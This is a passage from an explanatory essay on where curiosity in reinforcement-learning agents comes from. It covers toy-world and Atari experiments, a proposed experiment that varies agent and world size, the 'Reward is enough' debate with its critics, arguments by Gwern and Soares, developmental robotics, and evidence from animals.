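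- Random behaviour supplies the data. The Frozen Lake agent learned entirely from records of random play. In the Atari comparison, every agent except the one with NoisyNets began with purely random actions and cut them to 1% over the first million frames, so the agents with bonuses had another source of exploration as well.
- Starting values are optimistic. In Singh and colleagues' box world, they made the agent explore even when its reward was based only on eating.
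- The world has few states. An agent that steps left or right at random needs about 100 steps on average to reach the end of a corridor 10 steps long, and about 10,000 if the corridor is 100 steps long. In the short one, an experimenter could easily mistake chance for curiosity. The smallest puzzle in the lookup-table experiment had only 27 states.
- Researchers tune a method on one game. All four bonuses that Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge* did worse than epsilon-greedy on *Gravitar*.

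### Where toy worlds are strong

The Atari comparison showed that the bonuses did not transfer, but not why. The explanation about replaying surprising moments is a suggestion, and testing it would mean training many more agents with that part removed. In MultiRoom, Henaff and colleagues could identify a cause because they changed one thing at a time. When they changed only the number of maps, performance with the lifetime bonus fell from 0.99 to zero. When they then changed only what the bonus counted, performance recovered.

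Small worlds also allow measurements that are impossible in large ones. Wu and colleagues could calculate the best choice in every situation and compare their agents with it. Bastankhah and colleagues could give a single room a different vector and watch the agent avoid that room. Bsuite is a collection of small experiments that each target one ability. Conserva and colleagues say it makes results easy to interpret, though its users cannot change the size of the worlds.

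A toy world can also refute a general claim. In Sorg and colleagues' grid with the dark room, a limit on the agent's senses made it worthwhile to avoid the unpredictable, so limits do not always make curiosity useful. Toy worlds provide much weaker support for general claims. An agent may explore in one gridworld because of something peculiar to that grid, and a failure to explore there is little evidence about compression if the agent had no need to compress.

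### Varying the agent and the world separately

Researchers can address that last difficulty by shrinking the agent along with the world. Binz and Schulz varied the size of their agents but kept the same kind of bandit, while Henaff and colleagues varied the number of maps but kept the same agent. A test of the compression claim needs to vary both the agent and the world, because the claim concerns the agent's size relative to its world.

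Suppose a world is made of rooms, each with its own rule that takes 10 bits to store. A small world has 256 rooms, or 2,560 bits of rules, and a large one has 16,384 rooms, or 163,840 bits. The agent plans with a predictive model that can hold either 640 or 40,960 bits. It is rewarded for a task that is easier if it knows a room's rule, and it gets no bonus for novelty, learning or varied actions. This storage limit applies only to the predictive model, because Binz and Schulz's limit on the whole strategy may have removed the ability to plan.

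At intervals the program puts the agent at a junction with three doors at equal distances. One leads to a room it knows, one to a room of pure noise and one to a room whose rule it has not learned. The experimenter records how often it picks the unlearned room. Because the doors are always equally close, a larger world contains more to learn without being harder to cross. The hypotheses predict different patterns of preference for the unlearned room:

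| Agent and world | Share of the rules that fits in the model | Limits produce curiosity | Curiosity must be built in | Task reward teaches exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent, small world | 1/4 | Moderate | None | Weak |
| Large agent, small world | All, 16 times over | Little or none | None | Strongest |
| Small agent, large world | 1/256 | Strongest | None | Weakest |
| Large agent, large world | 1/4 | Moderate | None | In between |

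The predictions in the last column follow from the earlier bandit and memory experiments. A larger agent is better at using what it finds, and in a smaller world each room recurs more often, so knowing the room's rule is more useful. This order is the reverse of what the compression claim predicts. The two cells with a share of 1/4 test whether only relative size matters. If it does, both agents should show the same preference, even though one is 64 times as large. This comparison requires varying the world as well as the agent.

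The smallest agent in the largest world may be too limited to learn any rule well. Its behaviour would then collapse, which Csaky counts as evidence against the hypothesis. Testing several intermediate sizes would show whether curiosity rises and then falls as the limit on computation tightens, or never rises.

Before trusting any of these results, the experimenter should apply Kumar and colleagues' two tests. If extra capacity doesn't reduce prediction error in the large world, or if an agent that stops learning does just as well, the limit isn't binding. Each cell should also include some agents with a learning-progress bonus. If a small agent with the bonus still ignores the unlearned rooms, it can't act on such a drive, so the lack of a preference in the agent without the bonus doesn't show whether the drive would emerge.

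The experimenter should run every experimental condition once with optimistic starting values for unvisited rooms and once with pessimistic ones, because a preference that disappears in the pessimistic runs came from the starting values. Repeating the experiment with pictures instead of coordinates would check whether the result depends on a convenient description of the world.

A final version separates the weak claim from the strong one. The agents can still learn the rules, but the rules never affect the task, and training lasts long enough for the agents to learn that too. If task reward taught them to explore, they should stop choosing the unlearned rooms. If an agent with pessimistic starting values and no bonus kept choosing those rooms over the noise, that would be the first good evidence that a limited predictor had come to value learning for its own sake.

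## The dispute over whether curiosity must be built in

No experiment so far has varied both the agent and its world in this way, so people are still arguing from partial evidence about where curiosity comes from. Some of their disagreements also arise because they mean different things by "curiosity" and "built in".

### Whether task reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) makes the most general case against building in abilities one by one. It proposes that an agent that maximises a single reward in a rich enough world will develop perception, memory, language and most other abilities associated with intelligence, because it can't get much reward without them. For example, a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger has to identify good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves.

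Curiosity is not on their list of abilities, but some of their examples involve exploration. An animal may hit a nut with a rock to see whether it breaks, or turn its head to check for predators, which takes time and energy. On their account, animals do such things because the information is worth more than what they give up to get it, as in the slot machine example.

Silver and colleagues also argue from limited capacity. A child might need to know about ice and polar bears if born in the Arctic, or about savannah and lions if born in Africa. No brain can hold at birth the knowledge for every possible life, so the child has to learn what its own life requires. This shows that a limited agent must learn, but not that it must seek anything out, since it could learn from whatever happens to it. Silver and colleagues need reward to explain the seeking. They write that prediction can help an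 agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions, so they disagree with anyone who expects curiosity to come from prediction alone.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much. For curiosity, the objection is partly justified, because defenders of the hypothesis can explain an agent that explores by saying that exploring brought reward, and one that doesn't by saying that its world wasn't rich enough. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go from a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. But its designers also gave its search a bonus for moves it had tried less often, so AlphaZero is poor evidence that exploration emerges from reward alone.

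A reward that is sufficient in theory can still be useless in practice. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't show an engineer how to build a signal that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. They accept that an agent might develop its own inner rewards, including rewards for exploring. But it would have to modify its own structure to do so, and they think it is more practical for designers to supply several rewards from the start.

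They also object to combining different goals into one number, as designers do when they add a curiosity bonus to the task reward. Suppose an agent can spend a day in one of three ways. Plan A brings 10 units of food and no information, plan B brings 10 units of information and no food, and plan C brings 4 units of each. For any weights on food and information that add up to 1, either A or B scores at least 5, while C scores 4. The agent therefore never chooses C, even if it needs some food and some information every day. If it could alternate between A and B, it would average 5 units of each, which is better than C, so the objection matters only where alternating is impossible.

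### A songbird that has to practise

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) that a single reward can't produce some useful behaviour within an animal's lifetime. He gives the example of a young songbird that divides its time between practising its song and looking for food:

- If better singing brings more reward, a bad singer gets little from practising and looks for food instead, although it needs the practice most.
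- If worse singing brings more reward, the bird practises a great deal but learns to sing badly.
- If improvement brings the reward, a bird that improves slowly gives up, although it ought to keep going.

Rewarding improvement fails, which is also a problem for Schmidhuber's theory because a learning-progress bonus would have the same effect. According to Byrnes, the brain evolved to solve this problem by sending different reward signals to different parts of itself. The part that controls the song gets more reward the better the song sounds, and the part that decides whether to practise gets more the worse it sounds.

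Byrnes mainly objects that Silver and colleagues don't separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as maximising reward, with reproduction as the reward, then reward was obviously enough, since evolution produced human beings. If Silver and colleagues mean that an animal learns everything from one reward during its life, Byrnes thinks they are mostly wrong. Brains also learn by predicting what they will sense, use additional reward signals and contain circuits that genes fix in advance.

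Silver and colleagues allow for much of this. They expect agents to have some innate knowledge, because a newborn gazelle can't learn about lions by trial and error. In a footnote, they allow the agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal, provided it serves that goal, and cite the work on searching for the best reward for a limited agent. Satinder Singh co-wrote both papers. A built-in curiosity bonus is therefore compatible with their hypothesis. The critics have more reason to dispute Silver and colleagues' further conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex worlds will acquire these abilities in practice. The conjecture comes with no guarantee about how much experience that would take.

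### The conditions under which curiosity pays

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about deep learning, starts from the same hypothesis but doesn't expect every capable agent to be curious. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which also appears as a reply to Soares, Gwern argues that curiosity emerges only in particular combinations of agent and environment:

- The world must contain new things that evolution or earlier training could not have prepared the agent for, but not so much novelty that information is worthless.
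- The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward. Plants can't, and Gwern notes that they are never curious.
- It must live long enough to repay the cost of learning, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old.
- It must have a memory.

The earlier experiments support most of this list. The gambler should try the unknown machine with four pulls left but not with three, and Rentschler and Roberts's agents gained nothing from exploring when tasks did not recur or memory was very short. But Gwern also writes that useful abilities "will be learned", which is too strong. In Ray Maze, the RL² agents learned to spin in place even though exploring would have earned them more reward.

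Gwern argues that curiosity may be unnecessary for machines that pool what they learn, as play would be for a robot cat. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but a robot cat could start with an earlier robot's trained network and adjust it to its own body within seconds or minutes.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 gamblers face the same two machines and have one pull each. A gambler acting alone should choose the left machine, which pays 60% of the time. But if ten gamblers go first, try the right machine and report what happened, they give up only about 1 coin in total. The other 990 then use the right machine if it paid at least seven times out of ten, and the left machine otherwise. Averaged over all the payout rates the right machine might have, those 990 gamblers gain about 69 extra coins in total from the information.

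Gwern describes Thompson sampling carried out by a population of agents. Each agent receives one hypothesis and acts on it without doubt until the hypothesis succeeds or fails, and a shared model then learns from the results. No individual agent needs to be curious, or even appears to be, but the system as a whole explores because its designers chose to distribute the hypotheses this way.

Gwern also suggests that machines could learn from records of human exploration, including what must be hundreds of thousands of years of video of people attempting things like stunts. Silver and colleagues doubt that recorded data would be enough. Even many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, so an agent with a new problem still has to try things for itself.

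### Behaving curiously without valuing it

Nate Soares, in *a mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, is concerned with a different inference. People often tell him that an advanced AI will be curious as humans are, since otherwise it couldn't learn. He thinks they confuse three things:

1. Curiosity as something people enjoy and care about for its own sake.
2. Curiosity as a drive that evolution used to make animals behave in certain ways.
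3. Curiosity as a set of behaviours that help an agent understand the world, such as noticing a surprise and investigating it until it makes sense.

An AI that pursues difficult goals will probably need the behaviours that curiosity produces, but it won't necessarily have the drive or care about learning for its own sake. Soares compares this with survival. A robot can't fetch coffee after a truck has hit it, so it may reject plans that involve stepping in front of trucks even if it has nothing like a fear of death.

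Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an alternative to a curiosity drive in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An agent can estimate the value of information, as in the gambler's problem, and investigate when the information is worth more than the resources needed to get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can make such a calculation even for discoveries that seem too unexpected for it, such as treasure found by digging up an odd patch of soil merely to see what is there. The agent can learn from experience how often investigations that look pointless turn up something valuable. If one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 coins, digging is worth 2 coins on average, so the agent should dig whenever it costs less than that. It could also adopt a simple rule, such as always investigating strange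 noises and checking odd soil only when that is easy. From outside, an agent with such a rule would look much like one with a curiosity drive, but it would have reason to drop the rule once the investigations were no longer worthwhile.

A commenter on Soares's post accepts that a superintelligent agent could use planning to produce curious behaviour, but asks, "how do you get there?" An agent that is still learning doesn't know enough to calculate what information is worth. A curiosity drive gives it extra reward to learn from, so it can improve its models and abilities through play. The commenter therefore expects powerful AI systems to have such drives unless developers make a considerable effort to avoid them.

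Sorg and colleagues' experiment with the worm supports both sides, at different stages. A reward for actions not taken recently helped agents that could plan only a few steps ahead, but not those that could plan eight. A drive can also become a nuisance, as it may have done for the RND agent that risked losing a life by jumping over a skull for no points. The commenter's argument explains why developers might supply a drive, or why an outer search might select one, but not how a drive would arise in an agent without either.

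It is less clear what happens to a drive once an agent no longer needs it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation, given the chance. They also concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. In the experiments by Alet and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, the best rewards stopped encouraging exploration when it was no longer useful. But the outer search had shaped those rewards in advance, and the agents did not decide to give up a drive themselves.

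### Building curiosity into robots

Researchers in developmental robotics study how robots could learn as infants do, and they usually build curiosity in. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and their co-workers rewarded robots for learning progress. The robots chose activities partly at random but favoured those likely to reduce their uncertainty. They learned what they could do with various objects and later began to interact with other robots by making sounds. Nobody had programmed this order, which depended on what a robot could learn at the time. As in infants, development followed regular stages but varied between individuals. One simple drive can thus save the designer from planning a whole curriculum, which is a strong argument for building curiosity in.

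Csaky, whose *Artificial Agency Program* appeared in February 2026, also writes learning progress into the agent's objective. At each step the agent receives

r − λ_O C_O − λ_E C_E − λ_C C_C − λ_M C_M

The four C terms are penalties for observing, acting, computing and keeping memories, and each λ sets the weight of one penalty. To find r, the program compares the old and new models, as in Schmidhuber's formula, but only on the observations that follow the update. The agent therefore gets the reward only after making those observations.

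Suppose looking into a box would bring a learning reward of 3 and use 2 units of observation. With λ_O at 1, the agent gains 1 by looking. If λ_O rises to 2, it would lose 1, so it leaves the box alone. A tighter limit on observation can therefore directly reduce exploration under this objective. Csaky also expects an agent to respond to its limits by acquiring better senses or more memory when the extra learning would outweigh the resources they use.

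Csaky builds curiosity in through a reward, r, but also suggests that the agent's limits might produce it anyway. Testing that suggestion would require removing r and keeping the costs. The first study Csaky proposes, in small puzzle worlds, would train the agent on the full objective. Its comparisons vary the costs, the senses and the way the agent deliberates, but none removes r. If the agent sought out things to learn, the built-in reward would be enough to explain it.

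### Evidence from animals

People and some other animals behave as though information had value in itself. In laboratory gambles, monkeys have given up some of their water, and people some of their money, to learn sooner what they had won, although knowing could not change the result. This is close to the test with the closed box, and an agent that valued information only for its use in decisions would not make this trade. As with the box, the behaviour could be a habit, or people may dislike waiting in suspense.

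*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, published in October 2026, cites experiments in which mice sought out highly variable sights or sounds. Their preference persisted, and even grew, after they were familiar with how the stimuli worked. A mouse driven by learning progress should have lost interest as it ran out of things to learn, so these mice seem to have wanted variety. The preference also differed between strains, which suggests that part of it is inherited.

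Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* argues that evolution probably gave the brain many specific training goals, which help different parts of the cortex learn what an animal needs in its environment. The essay draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into one system that learns from experience and another that steers that learning. If this is right, an animal could inherit an interest in faces or strange noises without having a general drive to learn.

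The fruit-fly experiment in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* compared 20 rewards as possible drives. In real flies, activity in one brain region predicted whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. The researchers tested whether the simulated flies' networks contained similar information, and whether earlier movement alone predicted the turn. Nine of the 20 rewards produced simulated flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions for the real flies and for the two simulated flies that did best on both measures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

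| | From brain or network activity | From earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Agent rewarded for varied, distinguishable behaviours | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Agent rewarded for novelty (Never Give Up) | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The novelty agent's figures were closer to the flies' in both columns. The researchers nevertheless prefer the agent rewarded for distinguishable behaviours, because its two figures have the same ratio as the flies' (about 1.1). That agent also reproduced the differences between individual flies, some of which turn mostly left and others mostly right, and the way their brain activity relates to speed and turning. The evidence for this kind of reward is respectable, but its strength depends on which measures count most.

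The researchers suggest that a fly's small brain favours one fairly fixed way of exploring, while evolution spreads different ways across the population, so that together the flies cover more ground than if they all behaved alike. This resembles Gwern's population of stubborn agents. If the suggestion is correct, limited computation made the individual fly less flexible, and variation across the population made up for it. But a fly could inherit a tendency to turn left without having any drive to explore. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers supplied the intrinsic reward for every simulated fly trained with one, and each of those flies chose among seven ready-made movements.

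### Whether evolution counts as building in

If animals inherit curiosity, it is "built in" in the sense that they have it before they start to learn, but not in the sense that a person specified it. Vamplew and colleagues describe how animals can inherit a drive that nobody specified. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but it produces animals that pursue food, company and sex without needing any idea of reproduction as a goal. It could have produced curiosity in the same way.

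Birth separates what an animal inherits from what it learns, but many artificial agents have no such dividing line. An RL² agent, for example, trains on thousands of tasks and then attempts a new one with its weights fixed. We could call the training its evolution and say it inherited its way of exploring, or call it childhood and say the agent learned to explore. No experiment could show which is right, because both describe the same events.

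Other disagreements are also about words. Gwern calls curiosity an "emergent drive" where it increases reward, whereas Amayuelas and colleagues would not call an agent curious if task reward alone determined its choices. They could agree on everything an agent does and still disagree about whether it is curious. Silver and colleagues likewise disagree with their critics partly over whether an agent with several inner rewards still counts as maximising reward.

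Researchers can measure how much a curiosity drive helps by giving agents with and without a curiosity bonus the same amount of experience and comparing their performance. So far, the result has depended on the task and the learning algorithm. Experiments could also show whether a drive outlasts its usefulness. A researcher could train an agent with a bonus until it plans well, remove the bonus, continue training on the task alone, and then test whether the agent still gives up reward to open boxes that it has learned are useless.

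Csaky's suggestion that limits alone could lead an agent to seek learning could also be tested, but people might disagree about what a positive result meant. An agent penalized for every observation, action and memory is already receiving a negative reward. If it began to look for things to learn to reduce those penalties, Csaky could say that its limits had made it curious, while Silver and colleagues could say that reward had been enough.
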